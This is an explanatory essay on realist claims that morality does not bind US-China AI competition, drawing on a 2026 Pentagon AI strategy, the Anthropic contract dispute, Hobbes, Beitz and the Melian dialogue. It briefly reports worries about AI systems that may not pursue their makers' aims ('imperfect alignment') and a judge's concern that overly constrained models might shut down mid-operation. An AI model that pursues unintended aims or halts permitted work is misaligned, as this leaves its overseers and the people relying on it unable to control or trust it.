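# Realist claims that morality does not constrain great-power AI competition

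## What the claim says and who makes it about AI

Some realists hold that morality does not constrain great powers competing over artificial intelligence (AI), because no government stands above states and each state must secure its own survival. Realism is a family of theories that explains international politics by power, interest and insecurity. It is unrelated to "moral realism", the view in metaethics that there are moral facts. In practice, the great powers in question are the United States and China, which compete over AI models, the chips that run them, and the weapons and intelligence systems that use them. The moral limits in dispute include duties not to hand killing over to machines, not to spy on whole populations, and not to field systems that their makers cannot reliably control.

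### Three theses under one name

Someone who says that morality does not apply between rival powers may mean any of three things:

- *Prediction:* states will not observe moral limits when they seek an advantage in AI.
- *Exemption:* states have no duty to observe such limits. The general form of this view is international moral scepticism, on which moral requirements bind individuals but not states in their dealings with one another.
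- *Priority:* states do have moral duties to outsiders, but the survival of the state outranks those duties when they conflict.

People who make this claim easily slip from predicting that states will ignore a moral duty to concluding that the duty does not bind them, which is a mistake. Suppose a tax inspector knows from long experience that every restaurant in a town hides part of its cash takings. She can forecast next year's returns quite accurately, but she cannot tell from her forecast whether the restaurants owe the tax. Similarly, an analyst may be right that Washington and Beijing will both field autonomous weapons before anyone can show that the weapons tell soldiers from civilians, but that does not settle whether either government is morally permitted to do so. To conclude that they are, a realist needs a further premise, perhaps that states cannot act otherwise or that a duty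 lapses when others ignore it. Any such premise needs a separate defence, because evidence about how states behave does not justify it.

The exemption and priority theses also differ, although they lead to the same advice in many hard cases. If a government tests a targeting system on villagers in a weak neighbouring country when a simulator would have given equally good results, it does nothing wrong under the exemption thesis, but it does under the priority thesis, because its survival did not require the test. The priority thesis is more demanding only if "survival" is defined narrowly. A government that counts every gain in speed, market share or prestige as a matter of survival can accept the priority thesis and never have to put another duty first.

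### Anarchy, self-help and two kinds of realism

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules. The term does not imply disorder, and an anarchic world can go decades without a war between great powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, anarchy leads to self-help, in which each state is responsible for its own survival, defines its own interests and pursues power to protect them. Many realists base their picture of anarchy on Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a common power.

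When states rely on self-help, one state's defensive measures make others less secure and provoke them to respond. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. A government might, for example, train a model to find flaws in its own computer networks, but the same model can find flaws in a rival's. The rival has no good way to check how the model is being used, so it trains one too. Both governments now face a more capable opponent, though neither wanted to attack. The dilemma is good support for the prediction thesis because it explains how two cautious states could end up in a race. It also gives a purely self-interested government a reason to hold back, since alarming a rival makes the government itself less secure.

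The classical realism of E. H. Carr, Reinhold Niebuhr, Hans Morgenthau and George Kennan, which took shape around the Second World War, emphasises human nature and the statesman's judgement. The newer structural realism of Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer derives state behaviour from anarchy and the distribution of power, more or less regardless of who governs. A structural theory describes pressures on states, so without an added moral premise it can at most predict their behaviour.

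Few self-described realists claim that states are fully exempt from morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes "radical or extreme" realists from classical realists, who rejected the doctrine "that anything is justified by reason of state", a phrase the entry takes from the scholar Hedley Bull. Morgenthau made prudence, the weighing of likely political consequences, a part of political morality. The entry makes a subtler criticism of Waltz and many of his successors, who seldom raise ethical questions but whose work presupposes one ethics for private life and another for the state. A structural realist can fairly reply that a theory of what states do need not include a theory of what they should do.

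An unhedged claim that morality does not constrain great powers is easiest to find in Thucydides' history, where Athenian envoys in 416 BC tell the people of the island of Melos that justice is a topic for parties of equal strength, and that the stronger side gets what it can. Thucydides attributes this claim to the envoys, and on the encyclopedia's reading he did not share it, since Melos posed no real threat to Athens, and the Athenians, overrating their own strength, went on to attack Sicily and finally lost the war.

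### The Pentagon memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon as Secretary of War, sent a six-page AI strategy to the US military's senior leaders, including commanders and agency directors (Department of War, 2026). The strategy explicitly uses the vocabulary of realism, with one section heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", launched seven fast-track projects and asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

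The heading echoes Carr, who attacked interwar idealists as utopians. The section under it is about procurement. Hegseth rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'", asks for benchmarks of objectivity, and wants models free of vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He doesn't argue from international anarchy or cite any realist thinker, and he seems to use "realism" to mean toughness.

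The sentence closest to the realist claim comes earlier, in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", where Hegseth tells the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and in that sense he is telling the military to field models that may not pursue those aims. Administrators also use it for agreement among offices, and the nearby lines about cycle times and adoption rates fit that meaning too.

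On either reading, the sentence compares two risks. Someone who thought states were exempt from moral limits would not need to compare them, at least where the harm would fall on foreigners. Hegseth judges the risk from imperfect alignment to be the smaller one, but the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk and no threshold at which a defect in a model would justify delay. Some of the danger would also fall on American troops who rely on a faulty system, so the trade-off is partly a matter of military prudence and only partly a moral one.

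Hegseth keeps the law as a limit throughout. He tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, but the board may waive only "non-statutory" requirements. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, which ended on 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services. In a speech on 12 January, quoted by LexBlog, he defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the department uses securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department".

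The law does limit what a state can do with AI, but less than morality would. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's strategy does not mention the department's own AI ethics principles. The outlet reported that under "any lawful use", AI has to meet only the legal standard that governs force in general, although Hegseth did not expressly rescind the older preference for human control over autonomous weapons. A state also writes much of the law that binds it, so Congress can amend a surveillance statute and the Pentagon can revise its own weapons directive.

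In the memorandum, Hegseth predicts that military AI "is going to be a race" and puts speed first, within the law. He does not exempt that race from moral constraints. He opens by quoting an executive order that names "human flourishing" among the purposes of American dominance in AI, which suggests that moral ends have a place in the competition.

### What followed from "any lawful use"

The department had made this demand before the memorandum. In the fall of 2025, it told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to drop all its usage restrictions, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not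 yet do either job safely. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. If that is right, some surveillance could be lawful but unacceptable, and a contract that requires only lawful use would not prevent it.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He set a deadline of 27 February. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts. He eventually made the designation under two separate laws.

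In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's challenge, described the dispute as one over who decides which uses of AI are safe. Hegseth denied that a private company could enforce its concerns against the government, not that the concerns had weight. A person can hold that view and still believe that states owe a great deal to outsiders. Of the two disputed uses, only autonomous weapons raised the question of what a state owes to people outside its borders. The other concerned Americans, who live under a common government with courts, so international anarchy, the lack of a world government, cannot excuse what Washington does to them.

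Other companies accepted the term, though OpenAI did so with conditions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes" alongside limits that rely on existing rules. The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An amendment of 2 March bars anyone from intentionally using it for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the current rules even if the government later loosens them. It also maintains that it can check compliance because the models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software. The deal therefore includes the moral limits OpenAI cared about, mostly as legal and technical ones.

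In May the Pentagon's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that would deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department said the companies had agreed to "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald.

On 5 June Trump extended the policy across the national security agencies. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs them to end contracts with AI companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, is that no company should have the power to block, disable or materially alter a system the agencies rely on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, present the termination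 rule as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which makes it harder to read Hegseth's January sentence as indifference to whether the military can control its models.

The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Lin struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). His reasoning resembles the priority thesis because it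 gives military need more weight than a vendor's scruples. Both judges assumed that the law binds the government in matters of national security, but disagreed about whether the government had broken it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's products. Memos obtained by Breaking Defense (2026) set 29 September as the deadline for contractors to remove them. MeriTalk noted that Lin's ruling does not require the department to keep using Claude. In June, the department's technology chief said the transition was about two-thirds complete.

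### Other voices

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closer than Hegseth to a worked-out realist case. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever had it first a decisive military and economic advantage. He expects China to make a serious attempt to get it, and he wants the United States to stay well ahead. He thinks a world under a dictatorship's superintelligence would be much worse than one in which democracies lead. Because his argument depends on this moral comparison, it does not exempt AI competition from morality. He also wants a comfortable lead partly because it would leave time for safety work, which a neck-and-neck race would not.

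Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska address engineers more than governments. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), they predict that America's adversaries will build AI weapons without stopping to debate whether they should. They conclude that Silicon Valley has an obligation to help defend the country that made its success possible. Their book supports the prediction thesis about rivals and a version of the priority thesis at home. Obligation is its central term, so Karp and Zamiska can hardly believe that morality has no place in the contest.

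Official Chinese statements support none of the three theses. In a position paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations arms conference in December 2021, China urged countries, especially major ones, to develop the technology prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. Realists will reply that such statements are easy to make and that Beijing's conduct is the better guide. They may be right, but their reply concerns China's sincerity and does not refute the duty China affirmed. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the Anthropic affair as proof that Washington will not accept vendors' own "red lines" in national security contracts. As a description of how one great power behaves, the commentary could serve as evidence for the prediction thesis, but it has no bearing on the other two.

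### The argument in five premises

None of these people defends the whole argument for the claim, so anyone who wants to examine it has to piece it together. The argument needs five premises.

1. *Anarchy.* No authority above states can make and enforce rules for them, and a moral duty lapses where nobody enforces it.
2. *Necessity.* A state that accepts limits its rivals ignore will fall behind, so each great power has to compete without limits.
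3. *Survival through AI advantage.* Advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it overpower or dictate to all the others, so a state that falls behind in AI puts its survival at risk.
4. *The government's duty.* A government owes its first duty to its own state, and that duty overrides whatever it owes to people elsewhere.
5. *The emptiness of moral language.* When states appeal to morality they are only expressing their interests, so such appeals give a rival no reason to hold back.

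Therefore morality does not constrain great powers in their competition over AI.

The prediction thesis needs only the necessity premise and the first half of the anarchy premise. The priority thesis rests on the premises about survival and the government's duty. The exemption thesis needs more support, because its defender must also show that duties lapse without enforcement, that states literally cannot act otherwise, or that moral talk between states is empty. Otherwise, the defender can defend only the priority thesis, and must then explain which AI programmes survival requires.

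## Anarchy: does duty lapse where nothing enforces it?

Few people dispute the factual half of the anarchy premise, that no authority stands above states. The moral half, that a duty lapses where nobody enforces it, sounds wrong in ordinary life. A woman who borrows money from a friend without a witness or a written agreement still owes it. Anyone who thinks states are different has to explain why. The best-known explanation draws on Hobbes's *The English Works, vol. III (Leviathan)* (first published in 1651).

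### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes asks what people would have reason to do if no common power stood over them. They would be equal enough that even the weakest could kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. A few people enjoy conquest. The rest would be content with what they have, but they cannot be sure which neighbours to fear, so each does best to master the others before they master him. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, and likens it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

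In Hobbes's state of nature, each person has the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever he judges most likely to keep him alive. Almost anything might help, so the right extends to everything, "even to one another's body". Hobbes distinguishes this right from the laws of nature, which are rules for self-preservation that people can work out by reason. The first law requires everyone to seek peace as far as he can hope to get it. The second requires him to give up his right to all things if others will do the same. The third requires him to keep his covenants, which are agreements that at least one side has yet to carry out.

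Covenants are hard to keep without a government. Suppose two enemies agree to disarm, but neither does so immediately. One has to go first, and he can't be sure the other will follow because, as Hobbes puts it, "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition, greed and anger. Each is also the judge of his own fears, and nobody can overrule him. Hobbes concludes that any "reasonable suspicion" makes such a covenant void, and that whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". Under a government, the courts would compel the second party to perform, so the first party's fear is no longer reasonable and he has to keep the agreement.

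He therefore holds that the laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so everyone must want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, or in action, only when a person has enough security that others will observe them too, because someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself prey to others.

Realists apply this reasoning to states. Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, considers the result the most powerful argument for international moral scepticism, and he reconstructs it with some care before rejecting it. In outline, it runs as follows:

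1. No common power can enforce rules on states.
2. Without such a power, no state has adequate assurance that others will keep moral rules.
3. A state that keeps the rules while others break them endangers its own survival.
4. A moral rule requires an agent to act only if acting on it serves that agent's long-term interests.
5. Therefore no moral rule requires a state to act in any particular way towards other states, although every state would be better off if all of them kept such rules.

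### A training cap that neither side can check

Suppose the United States and China agree not to allow any training run larger than the largest so far. Training sets a model's internal parameters, and developers commonly measure a run's size by the number of calculations it takes. Each government can watch the other's data centres from space but cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a huge new model or answering customers' questions.

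An agreement between Washington and Beijing to hold back on AI would be what Hobbes calls a covenant of mutual trust, because each government would have to keep holding back long after signing. If Beijing broke the agreement, Washington might learn of it only when Beijing put the new model to use, and Beijing has the same worry about Washington. As in the security dilemma, that worry can make the agreement collapse even if neither government wants to cheat.

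Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, contrasts this account with modern warnings about arms races, whose proponents generally think the danger is avoidable or comes from mistaken perceptions. For Hobbes the conflict is genuine, because two states that both seek safety through superior power cannot both be superior. If Washington and Beijing each think they are safe only when ahead, proof that both were keeping to the cap would reassure neither. Verification can help only governments that would settle for something like parity.

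Hobbes also limits which suspicions can void a covenant. The fear must come from something that arises after the agreement, "some new fact, or other sign" that the other side will not perform. A worry that did not stop a party from promising cannot excuse it from performing. In the example, both governments knew when they signed that they could not see inside each other's data centres, so neither can later use that to justify breaking the cap. Washington would need fresh evidence, such as a large unexplained purchase of chips or a defector's testimony. Nor could it plead that it had never trusted the Chinese government, because Hobbes says that a fault which did not prevent the covenant does not discharge it.

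Hobbes's statements about covenants made without a government are hard to reconcile. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he says that covenants of mutual trust are invalid wherever either side fears non-performance, and that nobody can remove the cause of that fear while the natural condition of war lasts. Taken strictly, this means that no such covenant is ever valid without a government. Yet he also says that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Some commentators conclude that Hobbes recognised real obligations in the state of nature, even against self-interest. Beitz disagrees and reads his theory of obligation as purely prudential. On the first reading, a training cap would bind both governments until evidence of cheating appeared, whereas on Beitz's it would never bind them.

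### What Hobbes leaves standing

Even on the bleaker reading, states have more duties than the line that in war "nothing can be unjust" would suggest. Hobbes uses "injustice" to mean only the breach of a valid covenant. The duty to seek peace does not depend on a covenant, and it allows a state to use the methods of war only when it cannot obtain peace. The duty in conscience also requires "an unfeigned and constant endeavour". A government that signed a training cap and then worked to prevent anyone from checking its compliance would fail in that duty. So would a government that had good assurance of its rival's compliance and cheated anyway, because in Hobbes's view someone who does that is seeking war.

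Hobbes also replies to an imaginary opponent, the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him, especially when the gain is so great that he can safely ignore "the power of other men". Hobbes's contemporaries would have thought of seizing a kingdom, but a decisive advantage in AI fits the description at least as well. The Foole would advise a government to sign the cap, let its rival slow down, and race in secret.

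The reply has two parts. First, an act that can be expected to end in ruin is not reasonable just because luck saves the person who does it. Second, nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A person who shows that he considers deceit reasonable can find and keep allies only if they misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably count on that.

The point about allies is weaker against a state that seeks a decisive advantage, because it might not need allies once it had won. But it would still need them until then, and it could not know beforehand that it would win or that its own system would obey it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the point about foreseeable ruin, which depends on the odds and payoffs of racing. Hobbes also limits his reply to cases where the other party has already kept its side of the agreement or where some power can force the cheat to keep its own. The reply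 counts against a government that cheats on a rival it has seen holding back, but not clearly against one that cheats because it cannot tell whether its rival is holding back.

Realists like to quote Hobbes's description of kings in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. They less often quote his next sentence, which says that kings uphold the industry of their subjects by this posture, so the misery of individuals without a government does not follow. Bull considers this an important qualification, because the sovereigns who create international anarchy also make social life possible at home. He adds that states are harder to destroy than people. Spinoza noted that a person has to sleep every night, while a commonwealth can post a guard. Clausewitz noted that war never consists of a single blow and that a defeated state may recover. A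 state that trusts a cheat will therefore often survive to correct its mistake, while a person alone among enemies may not.

In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the law of nations is the same as the law of nature. Under it, every sovereign has the same right to protect his people as a person has to protect his own body. Sovereigns also have duties to one another, although they answer for them only in conscience and before God. Bull reads these duties as prudential rules for survival, which Hobbes called "articles of peace". They include giving up some liberty when others will do the same, keeping agreements made under duress, respecting envoys and submitting disputes to arbitration. Bull stresses that such rules have only "a conditional validity", because Hobbes recognised no society of states that could impose obligations on its members.

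Bull places Hobbes among the founders of the realist tradition because Hobbes frees states from moral constraints, at least where self-preservation is concerned. But Bull does not find Hobbes willing to say that everything is permissible under anarchy, and ends by calling him "a true philosopher of peace". Hanson's *Thomas Hobbes's "highway to peace"* (1984) suggests that it may be misleading to think of the Hobbesian tradition as realist at all. The liberty Hobbes grants to states is a liberty to preserve themselves, so a government that broke a cap on AI to win market share or prestige would need some other defence.

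### Does the world of states resemble Hobbes's state of nature?

Beitz attacks both the facts in the sceptic's argument and the moral theory behind it. He begins with the facts. Even if Hobbes was right about morality, he argues, the conclusion carries over to states only if their situation is like the one Hobbes described. For that, four things must be true:

- States are the only actors in international relations.
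- They are roughly equal in power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- Each can run its internal affairs independently of what others do in theirs.
- No state can reliably expect others to keep rules of cooperation without a superior power to enforce them.

Beitz argued in 1979 that international relations met none of these conditions. The United States and China in 2026 are a harder test of his argument than the world as a whole, because they are powerful rivals and each fears what the other might do with AI.

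On the first condition, Beitz points to alliances, regional organisations, multinational corporations and informal networks of officials, all of which can influence what governments do. Hobbes allowed for alliances but thought they would not last. Beitz replies that some have lasted long enough to contribute to peace. In AI, the leading developers are private companies, and one, Anthropic, openly refused the Pentagon's terms. But that dispute did not ease the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, so the existence of other actors is not enough to make two states less hostile.

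Private laboratories would make a training cap harder to keep because a company might exceed it without telling its government, so each government would have to vouch for work it does not do itself. But they would also make the cap easier to keep in one way, because a very large run needs chip suppliers, a power company and many engineers, any of whom could expose it.

According to Beitz, equality matters to the argument in two ways. It explains why no state can conquer the rest and end the anarchy, and it makes any first step towards cooperation too risky for a state to take. But real states are very unequal, and a strong one can sometimes take that step without much danger. If so, it may have a duty to take it even if a weak state does not. The philosopher David Gauthier had suggested that nuclear weapons were making states more equal, as Hobbes's argument requires. Beitz answered that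 most states would never have such weapons, and that those with them differed greatly in their ability to retaliate.

His answer works less well for the United States and China. The American arsenal is much larger, but each government has to assume that the other could destroy some of its cities in reply to an attack, so their vulnerability is probably close enough to equal for Hobbes's purposes. They need not be as desperate as Hobbes's individuals, though. Bull noted that many people thought nuclear vulnerability had made anarchy more tolerable, and that fear of death had led the Cold War superpowers to improvise rules for arms control and crisis management. A government that kept an AI cap while its rival cheated would still have its missiles. It would lose ground, perhaps a lot of it, but it would not have delivered itself to its enemy as Hobbes's first performer does. A realist can reply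 that AI might one day make those missiles useless, but that is a claim about what AI will be able to do, and the existence of anarchy doesn't support it.

Beitz argues that states are not independent, because they rely on one another for security and prosperity and often have to cooperate to pursue their own interests. The supply of AI chips illustrates this. American companies design many of the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and China refines most of the rare earths that electronics makers use. Beitz considers the objection that states which need more from one another also have more to fight over. He replies that violence often destroys what a state wants. A war over Taiwan would probably do so, because it could halt the chip production that much of the world's AI industry relies on.

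But a state can use another's dependence against it without going to war. Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in 2025 Beijing restricted exports of several rare earths. Both governments have since had good reason to rely on each other less. If China comes to make all its own advanced chips, the two countries will become more like Hobbes's independent individuals. A training cap would also become harder to check, because foreign suppliers could no longer report how many chips China had bought.

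On the last condition, Beitz follows the philosopher Kurt Baier in holding that a settled habit of keeping rules can provide assurance even where no power enforces them. States habitually deliver one another's mail, protect one another's diplomats and share information about disease. They can also punish a rule-breaker with censure, embargoes or exclusion. The United States and China take part in much of this. However, Beitz describes these as mainly areas in which no state benefits unless the others cooperate, whereas a country that cheated on a training cap would gain most while its rival was still keeping it. China's cooperation on matters such as mail is therefore no evidence that it would comply with a cap.

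Some verification would be possible. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need big buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Chip makers have sales records, and inspectors could examine computer logs if governments let them in. It would be harder to tell training from ordinary use, to find a training run split among several sites, or to notice that better methods had produced a stronger model with the same amount of computation. Neither government has publicly agreed to let the other inspect its data centres. The sceptic's claim about missing assurance is therefore close to true for frontier training.

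Beitz can accept this without giving up his general conclusion. He thinks international relations fall between the state of nature and domestic society, and he does not claim that good rules already cover every subject. His evidence refutes the claim that states have no reliable rules anywhere. A realist can still say that states have no reliable rules for the largest AI training runs, but that exempts only one kind of agreement, and only while the two governments cannot check compliance.

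### Must a moral rule serve the interests of everyone it binds?

Beitz also rejects the sceptic's moral theory, on grounds that do not depend on how much the United States and China trust each other. The first of his two objections is that states are not persons. Hobbes's individual may do whatever it takes to survive because he will otherwise die, but it is much less clear what it means for a state to survive. When an enemy threatens to kill a country's inhabitants, the state's right to defend itself plausibly rests on their right to live. This justification is weaker when only territory is at stake, because people often survive a change of borders, and weaker still when only a particular government is threatened.

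Beitz says the interests that count are those of people. He would therefore revise Hobbes's thought experiment so that people from different countries choose the rules for their governments. They would let a state put its own interests ahead of moral rules only where it lacked reliable assurance from others, and then only as far as needed to keep its people alive. They might excuse a government for breaking an AI cap to stop an imminent attack, but probably not for breaking it to protect its companies' exports.

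Beitz's second objection is that self-interest cannot account for what people ordinarily mean by morality. Suppose an American laboratory discovers a fault in its new model that will shut down hospital equipment in China, and it can fix the fault in an afternoon. No treaty covers the case, and the Chinese government might not do the same in return. On Hobbes's theory, as Beitz understands it, Washington has a duty to have the fault fixed only if doing so serves American interests. Most people would say that it ought to be fixed because patients could die. Beitz's own examples are the duty not to cause unnecessary suffering and the duty to help save a life when one can do so without unacceptable sacrifice or risk. People do not usually justify either duty by saying they expect others to reciprocate.

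The theory also has trouble with institutions that everyone finds useful. Someone who can enjoy the benefits of a rule while secretly breaking it has no self-interested reason to obey, yet most people think he cheats those who obey it. Beitz says people can explain this only by taking a moral point of view, from which each person's interests count as one set among many.

Beitz openly assumes that morality exists and that shared intuitions are some guide to it. Someone who doubts all morality can reject his examples, but must then also stop saying that burglars and fraudsters do wrong, and few realists would go that far. International moral scepticism, as defined earlier, is supposed to leave the morality of individuals intact, and Beitz's examples show how difficult that is. A sceptic could answer that governments are less willing than individuals to make sacrifices for outsiders. That may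 well be true, but it supports only the prediction thesis.

### What the lack of assurance changes

A Hobbesian can drop the claim that duties lapse under anarchy and still argue that the lack of assurance changes what a duty requires. Beitz concedes much of this. He says that unreliable expectations could affect the strength and extent of the principles that apply to states. In bad enough conditions, an impartial judge might even tell every state simply to preserve itself, as Hobbes would, but the judge would reach that conclusion by considering the interests of everyone affected.

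Beitz finds a precedent in Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist who answered Hobbes directly. Pufendorf held that natural law binds people's consciences before any government exists, but he expected less of states than of individuals. He thought, for instance, that treaties bind states only while they serve mutual interests, whereas individuals must keep their promises regardless. He expected less of states because people already enjoy safety inside their own states, and because states are less likely than individuals to put others' interests before their own.

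If duties survive in this weaker form, a state that cannot trust its rival must still try to create the conditions for trust. Beitz derives this from premises the sceptic accepts, including that every state would be better off if all kept certain rules. If a state can help bring that about without unacceptable risk, danger no longer excuses it from trying. To reject this conclusion, the sceptic would have to show that any step towards trust threatens the survival of the state that takes it.

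That is very hard to believe about AI. A government can pay for research into ways to check training runs, make its laboratories keep records that a future inspector could examine, and offer to open one data centre if its rival does the same. None of these steps requires it to hand over a model or give up a lead. The state that is ahead can safely do more, so the comfortable American lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for would increase Washington's obligations.

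Hobbes's lesser-known laws of nature give some idea of what an agreement would need. People who dispute the facts should accept an arbitrator, because nobody is fit to judge his own case. When two parties contradict each other and there is no other evidence, the arbitrator should rely on a third witness. Mediators should have safe conduct. In making peace, nobody should claim a right that he would deny to others. For a training cap, these rules suggest independent inspectors with guaranteed access, and the same ceiling for both countries. A freeze that let the United States keep models stronger than any China could build would be hard to reconcile with the rule about equal rights.

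Once some assurance exists, the Hobbesian argument supports conditional restraint. A state should keep to the cap while its rival appears to be doing so, depart from it only on new evidence of cheating, and go no further than the danger requires. How much assurance it needs depends on how much a cheat could gain before anyone noticed. Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months and inspectors would discover it within one. The honest side then loses at most a month before it can resume its own work. If discovery takes a year, the cheat has time to finish the model and use it. Governments can reduce the trust they need by inspecting more often, or by dividing the agreement into small steps so that neither side gives up much before it sees the other do the same. Hobbes's first performer can do neither, because he has to stake everything on one act.

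Some duties hold even without assurance that the other side will observe them. Hobbes excuses people from acting on the laws of nature because doing so might make them prey, but that excuse fails when restraint would not make a state less secure. It would not excuse the government in the earlier example, which needlessly tested its targeting system on villagers. Hobbes himself, in his law on revenge, calls it cruelty to hurt someone for no future good. Beitz's moral theory supports a more demanding duty. If states must prevent serious harm when the sacrifice and risk are acceptable, then a government should accept some military disadvantage to fix a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, whether or not its rival does the same. Beitz does not say how much disadvantage is acceptable, and he admits that very little is obvious about how strong such principles are.

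Neither of them shows that a state must stop training more powerful models while a rival races ahead, if stopping would put its own people's lives at serious risk. Defending such a demanding duty would require showing that the risk is smaller than realists believe, or that the race endangers those people more than stopping would.

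## Necessity: are states forced to compete without limits?

A realist who accepts that duties survive without enforcement may still think it pointless to criticise a great power for ignoring them. This argument, the plea of necessity, holds that the power had to act as it did, either because it had no other option or because no other option would have preserved it. The Athenian envoys at Melos made this plea long before the term "realist" was in use.

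### The envoys at Melos

In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a small island that Sparta had colonised. Thucydides writes in *The Peloponnesian War* that the Melians had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. Athenian envoys met the island's magistrates in private and demanded that Melos become an ally that paid tribute, which would let it keep its territory. The envoys refused to discuss whether Athens had any right to demand this.

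The Melians offered Athens friendship and neutrality. The Athenian envoys answered that Melian friendship would harm Athens more than Melian hostility, because its subjects would see it as weakness. Those subjects, they said, believed that a state stayed independent only if it was strong and Athens was afraid to attack it. They added that an independent island set an especially bad example for a naval empire. The Melians objected that attacking one neutral would turn all the others into enemies. The envoys replied that mainland states worried them little, and that the real danger came from islanders and discontented subjects.

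The Athenians also made the much broader claim that gods and men rule wherever they can "by a necessary law of their nature". They said that Athens had not invented this law and that the Melians would do the same if they had the same power. This claim fits badly with the argument about weakness, because if Athens could not help conquering Melos, it did not need a strategic reason to do so.

The Melians refused, trusting in the gods and in Spartan help, which never came. They twice captured part of the Athenian siege lines, but Athens sent reinforcements, someone inside the city betrayed it, and Melos surrendered that winter. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves, and later settled 500 colonists there.

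### Compulsion without human nature

Modern structural realists reach a similar conclusion without the envoys' claim about human nature. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz borrows his method from economics and treats states like firms. An economist can explain prices by market conditions without studying each firm's managers. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, criticises this school for leaving out what happens inside states.

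Waltz assumes that states want at least to survive, since they must survive to pursue almost any other goal. Under anarchy, they rely on self-help. States that do this badly lose ground, and others copy those that do it well, so over time governments with quite different beliefs come to behave alike. If one army's AI system cuts the time needed to plan an attack from days to minutes, rival armies will feel strong pressure to adopt something similar. *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, John Ruggie's review of Waltz's book, quotes Waltz's description of structure as "a constraining and disposing force". This description is consistent with strong pressure on states, but it does not imply that they have no choice.

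John Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, is more demanding. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change.
4. Survival is each great power's most important aim.
5. Great powers think rationally about how to survive.

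Mearsheimer infers from these premises that great powers fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain as much power as they can, because the strongest state is the safest. Waltz expects states to be more cautious, since a state that grabs too much power provokes the others to combine against it. According to Baripedia's *Structural Realism in the Modern World*, the difference is that Mearsheimer regards hegemony, or dominance over all rivals, as the most reliable form of security. He thinks the oceans make it practically impossible to dominate the whole world, so a great power normally has to settle for dominating its own region.

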